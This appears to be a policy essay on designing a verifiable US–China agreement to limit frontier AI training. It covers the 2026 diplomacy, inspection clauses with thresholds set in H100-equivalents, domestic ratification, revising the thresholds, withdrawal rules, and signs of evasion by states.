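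Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts told CBS that working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

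On 29 September Trump signed a document with the heads of several technology companies at the White House. *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reports that American media described it as covering "internal and external review" of AI. The document is between the US government and American companies, so it gives China no right to check anything. Still, companies that have dealt with outside reviewers might later find inspectors easier to accept.

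By mid-November the United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether this would affect the coming summit. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity. She objected to dividing countries by ideology or forming small, closed and exclusive circles, but didn't threaten to cancel anything (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

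Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again three days later in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. That first phrase could describe anything from a list of forbidden uses to an inspection treaty, so it isn't much of a commitment until the governments define it in writing.

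Bessent described the clearest result the next day, when he told an American broadcaster that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. It would also be extremely difficult to check, since an inspector who counts chips learns nothing about who approves an air strike. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

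| Date | Agreed by both | Proposed, or reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To start a government dialogue on AI | Formal announcement from Beijing only |
| 20 September, New York | To meet again about AI | American proposal to notify each other of serious incidents |
| 23–25 September, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | The term "super intelligence", in the American text |
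| 19 November, Shenzhen | No joint text on AI announced | Human involvement in military decisions, as described by Bessent; "minimum guardrails", in press reports |

Nothing in the middle column limits training or requires either country to admit anyone. The Chinese list from September does not mention inspections, any other form of verification or a compute threshold. If officials have discussed inspections in private, neither government appears to have announced it.

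An incident channel can later become useful for inspections. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication links meant to prevent misunderstandings. The INF Treaty followed in December, and the two governments used the centres to send the notifications it required, including notice of inspections. The American and Chinese channel could carry the same sort of message. But Washington and Moscow had nearly finished negotiating their treaty by September 1987, whereas Washington and Beijing haven't begun negotiating one.

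### How far should the dialogue go?

American analysts disagree about what the dialogue should try to achieve. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, recommended a limited exchange about new threats and the best ways to detect and reduce dangerous AI abilities. Officials would handle the sensitive parts, and researchers outside government could discuss the rest. Carnegie thinks the most valuable result could be shared methods of testing whether a model can, for example, discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control.

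Such an exchange could start at once, without inspectors, and it suits an administration that distrusts global governance. But neither government would know any more about what the other was training, so *p* in the rule above would stay at the level that satellites and spies already provide.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted more from the September meeting. It argued that efforts to control AI most need more time, which the two governments could provide by jointly slowing frontier AI development. One of its five proposals was a joint statement by Trump and Xi, but the two governments published separate lists.

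Staff of the major AI developers had also called for preparations to slow down. They published a letter to the US government on 28 July 2026, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. More than 1,300 of them signed it, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington. They asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (research that AI systems do themselves) through international coordination. This is a more modest request than a slowdown, and the letter doesn't bind their employers. Still, many of the signatories presumably work with the systems that inspectors would examine.

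IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the same two tasks. IFP says the aim is to create "option value", so a government could support the work without having decided to sign a treaty. The case for starting early is quite strong, because most of the technical tools still need years of work and a government that waited for a crisis would have to sign without them or not sign.

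It is harder to say whether the two countries can safely do this work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for subjects on which rivals could cooperate without giving away much, and found verification research well suited. There is also a practical reason to work together, since each country would have to assume that a monitoring device designed by the other alone contained a backdoor.

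Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, discusses how to turn a goal for AI governance into a concrete, checkable claim. It describes three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

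A visit to a data centre seems to fall under oversight or infrastructure, while Dong's cryptographic records are a form of proof. The distinction is useful to drafters because a government that refuses visits might accept another approach. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that practical arrangements both countries could accept will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies. Chinese and Western scholars have therefore agreed on how to study the problem, but this still falls short of the two governments agreeing to be inspected.

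The same dialogue could cover both the modest exchange and the preparation of verification. The disagreement is over what happens if it covers only the exchange. War on the Rocks, an American site on defence and foreign policy, draws a warning from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and both continued them for decades. Governments that can't agree on inspection may likewise limit only what is easy to see. For AI, that could mean a cap on the size of new data centres, which satellites can check, with no limit on what anyone trains inside them.

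### The designs from Washington and Beijing

A reciprocal duty on the two countries looks like the easiest design for them to accept. The missile treaties used this design, and it does not require a global body of the kind that Kratsios opposes. It also fits the language of the September visit, when, according to the Chinese list, both sides agreed to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

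Equal duties would affect the two countries differently, however. Washington would learn much more than Beijing from the first round of declarations, because public data cover American sites far better than Chinese ones. China might ask for something in return, most obviously chips, but the United States has so far refused to discuss chip controls alongside AI safety. The United States would have more sites to open, and its companies probably have more methods worth copying, so each government could plausibly claim to be giving up more than the other.

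A purely reciprocal duty also leaves out third states, which in the illustration raised the leader's minimum from 75 per cent to certainty. The United States could restrain some of them through its control of chip exports. China has less leverage of that kind and would surely ask about data centres that American companies use in allied countries.

The two governments could instead write a rule for everyone and keep control of it, as in MIRI's November text. This would cover third states and protect both powers from being outvoted, but it fits badly with what each says in public. Kratsios's objection to global control may be weaker if Washington holds a veto, but the agreement would still give an international inspectorate access to American companies. China could hardly run the world's AI rules from a council of two after objecting to small, closed circles. A wider council would answer that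 criticism. Beijing is used to such a body as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, but it would probably want a veto on the new council as well.

Each government would most like an exemption for itself, and the outcome depends on what is exempt. If both powers stayed outside the cap, as the nuclear-weapon states stay outside the NPT's ban, neither would disclose anything or give up any training, and each would gain only the restraint of third states. Other governments would have little reason to agree, and competition between the United States and China, the source of most of the danger, would continue.

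If the cap bound both powers but each could close its military sites to inspectors, disclosure would do less harm and cheating would be harder to catch. Suppose the exemption cuts the leader's loss from disclosure, *D*, from 30 to 10. A rival that wanted to cheat would use an exempt site, so the chance of catching it, *p*, might fall to 10 per cent. The leader would then gain 0.1 × 60 = 6 points and lose 10, so it would refuse under the simple rule. The state behind would gain 8 points, and would also refuse unless its own loss from disclosure fell below 8. Each power should therefore want the other's exemption to be narrow, which gives both a reason to accept a narrow one for themselves.

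### Consent at home

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but they would still need many Republican votes. They also can't start the process, because the president negotiates and signs treaties and decides whether to send them to the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 2029.

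American public opinion offers some support for an agreement. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent found it too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites the poll and adds that a majority of both parties' supporters, of every age group and of both sexes thought AI was developing too fast. But the question was about speed, and respondents might answer very differently if asked whether Chinese officials should be allowed into a data centre in Texas.

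The US Senate has a mixed record on treaties with inspections. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it, and attached 28 conditions. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Like the United States, China has signed that treaty but not ratified it. Senators would also consider which countries were exempt, as they did before the Kyoto Protocol, so a clause that bound China equally would be more likely to win their support.

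Letting inspectors into private companies in the United States requires a law passed by Congress as well as Senate approval of the treaty. The Fourth Amendment protects private premises against unreasonable searches, so Congress had to pass a separate law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1998 law sets out how officials obtain a warrant when an owner refuses entry. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The Convention itself gives no state a right to refuse in this way. Congress could therefore add a broad exemption that the drafters of an AI agreement had kept out, and the House of Representatives, which does not vote on treaties, would vote on the law implementing the agreement.

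An international agreement can avoid the two-thirds rule if Congress approves it by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for the first agreement limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles. This takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, though opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 supporters. A 1961 law allows either route for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, but lawyers would argue about whether a cap on AI training is a limit on armaments.

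The president could also make an agreement alone, and might be able to open the government's own computers to inspection that way. He would probably still need a law to force private companies to accept a training cap or foreign inspectors. The next president could also drop the agreement. Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 without a treaty, and Donald Trump left the deal in 2018. China might therefore refuse to open its sites to inspectors in return for a promise that could end after a US election.

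China's procedure is simpler. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides on ratification and is very unlikely to refuse a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders support. Resistance would come earlier and in private, from the armed forces, the security services and perhaps the chip industry. China has experience with foreign inspectors, who regularly visit its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

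Slow approval in Washington could also make a treaty's compute threshold outdated before inspections began. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, and the Senate approved it in 2004, but it took effect only in 2009, after Congress had passed the necessary law. If an AI treaty took just three years from signature to entry into force, and better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed to train a given model sixfold each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at signing would need about 5 × 10²³ when the treaty took effect.

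## Combining the two duties and revising them over time

If a threshold can go out of date before a treaty takes effect, the treaty needs a procedure for changing it. A drafter can also combine the two kinds of duty, for instance by applying inspections to the United States and China from the start and to other states later, once they reach a threshold.

### Frontier states first

In the quickest combination, the United States and China admit inspectors as soon as they ratify the agreement. Other states sign early but only have to submit a short yearly declaration until one of their sites passes the threshold. They then have to admit inspectors without further negotiation.

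Signing early matters because a state that has just built a large cluster has the least reason to sign. If an agreement invited states to join only once they passed the threshold, many would probably decline.

With this combination, the list of inspected states doesn't go out of date, and the two governments don't have to wait for a hundred others to sign. It also puts the first burden on the countries whose companies create most of the risk. But the other states still have to accept rules that two governments wrote, and in the first years an American or Chinese company could train models in a state that hasn't signed.

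MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the institute's draft in this way, as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

1. Washington and Beijing issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
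2. They open secure channels between officials, tell each other every year where their data centres are and how large, and give notice of training runs above an agreed size. Other countries begin voluntary declarations.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time gained to work on the safety problems.
6. They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

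The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of stage two, but they have not announced the chip tracking from stage one.

Under a second appendix, authorities start with the largest clusters, because these could break the training limit soonest and are the easiest to find. They begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day the agreement takes effect, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing the remaining clusters above 16 under monitoring takes up to two years.

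This timetable doesn't match Article V of the same draft, which gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A drafter who borrows from both should write a separate deadline for each cluster size. Otherwise a state whose universities own a few small clusters could be in violation by the fifth month.

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also begins with a deal between the United States and China, which it places in 2029. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the deal would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The supply-chain condition would bring in the Netherlands, for example, even if it had no site above a threshold. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the other countries were doing.

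### More inspection for larger sites

Alternatively, one threshold could bind every party from the start, with the amount of inspection increasing with computing capacity. Nuclear safeguards already do this with the square root of a plant's effective kilograms. An AI agreement could use

inspection days a year = 10 × √(C / 1,000),

where *C* is the site's capacity in H100-equivalents and sites below 1,000 receive no routine visits.

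On this scale, the American site Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, gets about 384 inspection days a year, or slightly more than one inspector every day. Denmark's Gefion, with 1,528, gets about 12 days. Gefion still gets about 31 times as many inspection days per H100-equivalent, but that ratio would be nearly 1,000 if every site had to employ one full-time official.

The square root also discourages owners from splitting sites. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents gets 100 inspection days, while four sites with 25,000 each get 50 days apiece, or 200 in total. Splitting reduces inspection only if some of the resulting sites fall below the minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents.

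This combination answers India's objection to permanent classes of states and spares small sites most of the burden. It is slower to negotiate because many governments must agree before it covers much outside the two frontier states. It also doesn't settle who sits on the council or sends the inspectors. American companies would receive most of the visits because they have most of the chips, and some senators would object even if the formula were neutral.

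### Extra duties on a common minimum

Every party could instead accept the same modest duties, and states on a list would take on extra ones. Each party would keep a chip register and admit inspectors to sites above a threshold. The listed states would also report large training runs in advance and let inspectors interview their developers' staff.

If an agreement combined both duties, American senators could no longer complain, as they did in 1997, that other countries had no obligations. Brazil or Ghana could point out that the richest states had accepted more than anyone else. But the parties would still have to decide which states to list, and the listed states might ask for a veto in return for their extra duties.

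Belfield's phases, which run from shared model tests to trial visits, build a common minimum first and leave inspections until last.

Belfield's chip agreement also has phases. It begins with a registry that could rely on reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, each supplier records who is responsible for every chip, and auditors check a random sample. New chips then get security features such as location checks, and in the last phase the members withhold chips from states that do not join.

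Under this order, reluctant governments have to do little at first. However, a registry based on those six companies would miss Huawei's chips. And if inspections come last, they may start years after they are needed for a training cap. A drafter could keep the early phases but move the trial visits forward, perhaps by having the United States and China each open one commercial site before they finish negotiating.

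### A model clause

The following clause uses parts of all three combinations. Letters in square brackets mark the blanks.

> 1. Each party declares every site on its territory with more than [A] H100-equivalents, built or under construction, whoever owns or uses the chips. It updates the declaration every [B] days. A party with no such site declares that it has none.
> 2. Each party admits inspectors to every site on its territory with more than [C] H100-equivalents. The United States and China do so from the day this agreement enters into force, and every other party from [D] days after joining. If a site passes this level later, the party admits inspectors within [E] days.
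> 3. The number of inspection days rises with the site's capacity, on the scale in Annex 1.
> 4. A party whose companies own the chips at a site on another party's territory, or train models there, gives the inspectors purchase records and training logs within [F] days of a request.
> 5. The states listed in Annex 2 also report every training run above [G] FLOP by their companies and agencies, wherever it takes place, at least [H] days before it starts.

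Published proposals differ widely on numbers like these. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, only four of which include such numbers. Their bans on training start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Three also set a minimum cluster size for requiring a licence or monitoring. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100s, and the other two use 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

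Suppose the agreement caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP and lists the United States and China in Annex 2. Parties declare sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents every 90 days and open those above 10,000 to inspection. States other than the United States and China have 90 days after joining to open their sites, and seven days to open any site that passes 10,000 later. Records are due within 14 days, and the United States and China report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP 30 days ahead. Annex 1 uses the square-root scale described above.

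The table applies the clause to three states. The United States is a frontier state. Indonesia hosts one known large site, at Batam, where the American company Oracle probably owns the chips. Chile joins with only a university cluster of 64 H100s, and three years later a company there opens a site with 12,000.

| | United States | Indonesia | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | All sites above 1,000 | Batam, with 84,000 | No such site |
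| Inspectors may enter | On the first day | 90 days after it joins | In year three, within seven days after the new site passes 10,000 |
| Inspection days a year at the largest site | About 384 | About 92 | About 35 |
| Reports large runs in advance | Yes | No | No |

The clause has no military exemption, so the United States would also have to open El Capitan, a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, to inspectors. The government would almost certainly ask for an exemption, which should go in a separate article with its own cap. If American developers stopped training large models, the sites would stay open to inspectors because the chips would still be there.

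In the Indonesian case, the United States has to supply Oracle's purchase records. If a Chinese developer rents the site for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, China has to report the run and supply the logs. But if the customer is from a country outside the agreement, no government has to supply the logs. Indonesia should therefore require every customer to accept disclosure to the inspectors as a condition of renting.

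The Chilean case shows why the deadline for new sites has to be short. At 40 per cent utilisation, 12,000 H100s can perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than a third of the cap, but only about 2.9 × 10²⁴ in seven days. Inspectors can be ready that quickly if they know about the site beforehand. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a site built at that speed would appear in at least one declaration before it opened. An owner who adds chips to an existing building could be much quicker, and the addition would have to be detected through sales records.

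### Who may change the numbers

An agreement should state the purpose of its threshold, because the purpose determines whether the number should rise or fall. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this number stays fixed while the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months. The paper cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Act allows updates to the threshold but has no formula for making them automatically.

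Raising the compute threshold makes sense for a rule meant to single out the very largest models, but a rule meant to catch a given level of danger has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. If a treaty doesn't state which purpose its threshold serves, one party can propose raising it and another lowering it, and each can describe its proposal as an update.

Under MIRI's November text, either the United States or China can block any lasting change, and even an emergency reduction lapses after 30 days unless both approve it. Review conferences take place every three years, but Scher and colleagues say they may need to be more frequent. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given model would fall 216-fold between conferences, though the draft's ban on research into better algorithms should slow this considerably.

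A yearly formula would lower the thresholds by default. The same draft lets its technical body test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need revising. Inspectors could use such tests to estimate the factor by which the compute needed for a given result has fallen over the past year, then divide the thresholds by it. The reduction would take effect unless two-thirds of the council voted against it within 30 days, while an increase would need two-thirds in favour. Because each reduction may bring in more states, the agreement could cap automatic reductions at a factor of four a year and require a vote for larger ones.

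The notice period should depend on what changes. With 30 days' notice of a change to the FLOP cap, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before the new limit applied, so developers might rush to train. The model clause prevents this in the listed states by requiring them to report such a run 30 days before it starts. A new host state needs longer, perhaps six months, to pass a law and train officials before inspectors arrive.

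Inspectors would already know about most of the newly covered sites, because parties declare sites well below the threshold for visits. If efficiency triples each year, the visit threshold falls from 10,000 to about 3,300 and then 1,100. A third reduction would take it below the declaration threshold of 1,000, so that threshold must also fall by then.

If lowering the threshold brings a new state under the agreement's inspection duties, that state should be able to appeal to a technical panel within 30 days. It could argue that the inspectors had miscalculated the efficiency gain or counted two unconnected sites as one. The panel would correct such errors but would not decide how much risk the parties should accept. During the appeal, inspectors could make one visit to count the chips and leave the rest of the inspection until the panel had decided.

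The parties may also need to replace the measure. Kaplan argues that the aim of pacing AI development is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors) without human oversight. A FLOP count measures this only indirectly. Changing the measure would affect every state's position at once, so it should require a two-thirds vote of all parties rather than of the council.

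### Leaving the list

Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state cannot change its class by changing what it does. The model clause would let a state leave Annex 2 once inspectors had found no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP by its companies or agencies for two years. The state would have to account for enough of its chip-hours to show that no such run had taken place. After leaving, it would no longer have to report runs in advance, but its large sites would stay open to inspectors.

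The same test could add a state to the annex as soon as inspectors found such a run. If Chile's new site completed one, Chile would have to report its next run in advance. The annex would name states only at the start, and membership would then depend on what states did. A government might object to being added automatically, so the rule should be in the agreement before anyone signs.

### Ending the limits and leaving the agreement

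Finke surveyed how international agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None specifies conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to withdraw before then. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, let either party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

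An AI agreement is likely to need more than this, because most governments will want to know when they can resume development. Finke calls a condition for raising the compute limit a "relaxation condition" and a condition for ending the agreement a "termination condition". He judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents.

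A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last year preparing to expand. Several years without serious AI incidents might show only that the permitted models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would track the danger best, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress.

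He therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which the parties set up a new body to propose the conditions. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on conditions by the end of the period, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

Finke takes this idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. His version sets the limits from the start and leaves only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

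The arrangement is weakest at the end of the five years. A government that wants to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Keeping the old limits until everyone agreed would prevent this, but would let the most cautious government block relaxation indefinitely. Under either rule, the register and the visits should continue for a year or two after the limits end. Otherwise, inspectors would have to find all the chips again if the parties reinstated the limits.

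Finke recommends four months' notice for individual withdrawal. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, which had been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The parties need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, but the four-month construction record is a safer basis for the notice period. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau had notice periods of four months or less.

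The argument holds only if the parties can't prevent or predict such a build-up. Finke acknowledges that large-scale monitoring of compute might change this, so an effective inspection clause weakens the case for short notice. He wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Four months is also short if the state that leaves is a frontier state, because it already has the chips. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run 29 days after the notice expired. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice and the removal or disabling of large clusters. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Finke assumes that the parties have no such power over each other and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

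A drafter could set two periods, so that a withdrawing state is free of the training cap after four months but must admit inspectors for twelve. The other parties could then see whether it had started a large run. If it refused the inspectors, the others would at least have an early warning.

### Signs that the clause is failing

If the threshold for visits is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the inspectorate should compare how many sites have 8,000 to 10,000 and how many have 10,000 to 12,000. Thirty in the lower group and five in the higher one would suggest that owners are staying below the threshold on purpose. Lowering the threshold to 8,000 might only move the cluster down to 7,900. A better response is to visit a random fifth of all sites between 5,000 and 10,000 each year and to count sites with the same owner together, so that staying just below the threshold no longer guarantees avoiding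 a visit.

Compute may also move to states outside the agreement. The register would show this as rising exports to those states, though it would not cover chips made there. Even a small share is enough to matter, because one per cent of the world's AI compute could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in nine days if the chips worked together.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. Members could refuse to sell chips to an outside country unless it let inspectors into the site where the chips would go, through a side agreement like those for missile bases under the INF Treaty. This requires China's cooperation, because otherwise Huawei could supply the same customers.

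Growing exemptions are harder to notice, because each request may look reasonable. Military sites are one source, but MIRI's November text also lets its technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and some of these exceptions can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which are otherwise banned. The inspectorate should publish the total exempt capacity every year, even if it keeps the sites secret. Each exemption should end after a year unless the state justifies it again. Once the total reaches an agreed ceiling, a state should have to give up one exemption to get another.

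Inspectors may also visit one group of states more often than others without a technical reason. Raw visit counts are weak evidence of this, because most visits will take place in the United States in any case. It is more useful to compare the inspection days each state received with the number Annex 1 prescribes. If Southeast Asian sites received 140 per cent of the prescribed days and European sites 80 per cent, the inspectorate should have to explain the difference to all parties. If it can't give a good reason, such as unexplained power use or missing chips, it should choose the next year's visits by a public random draw weighted by capacity.
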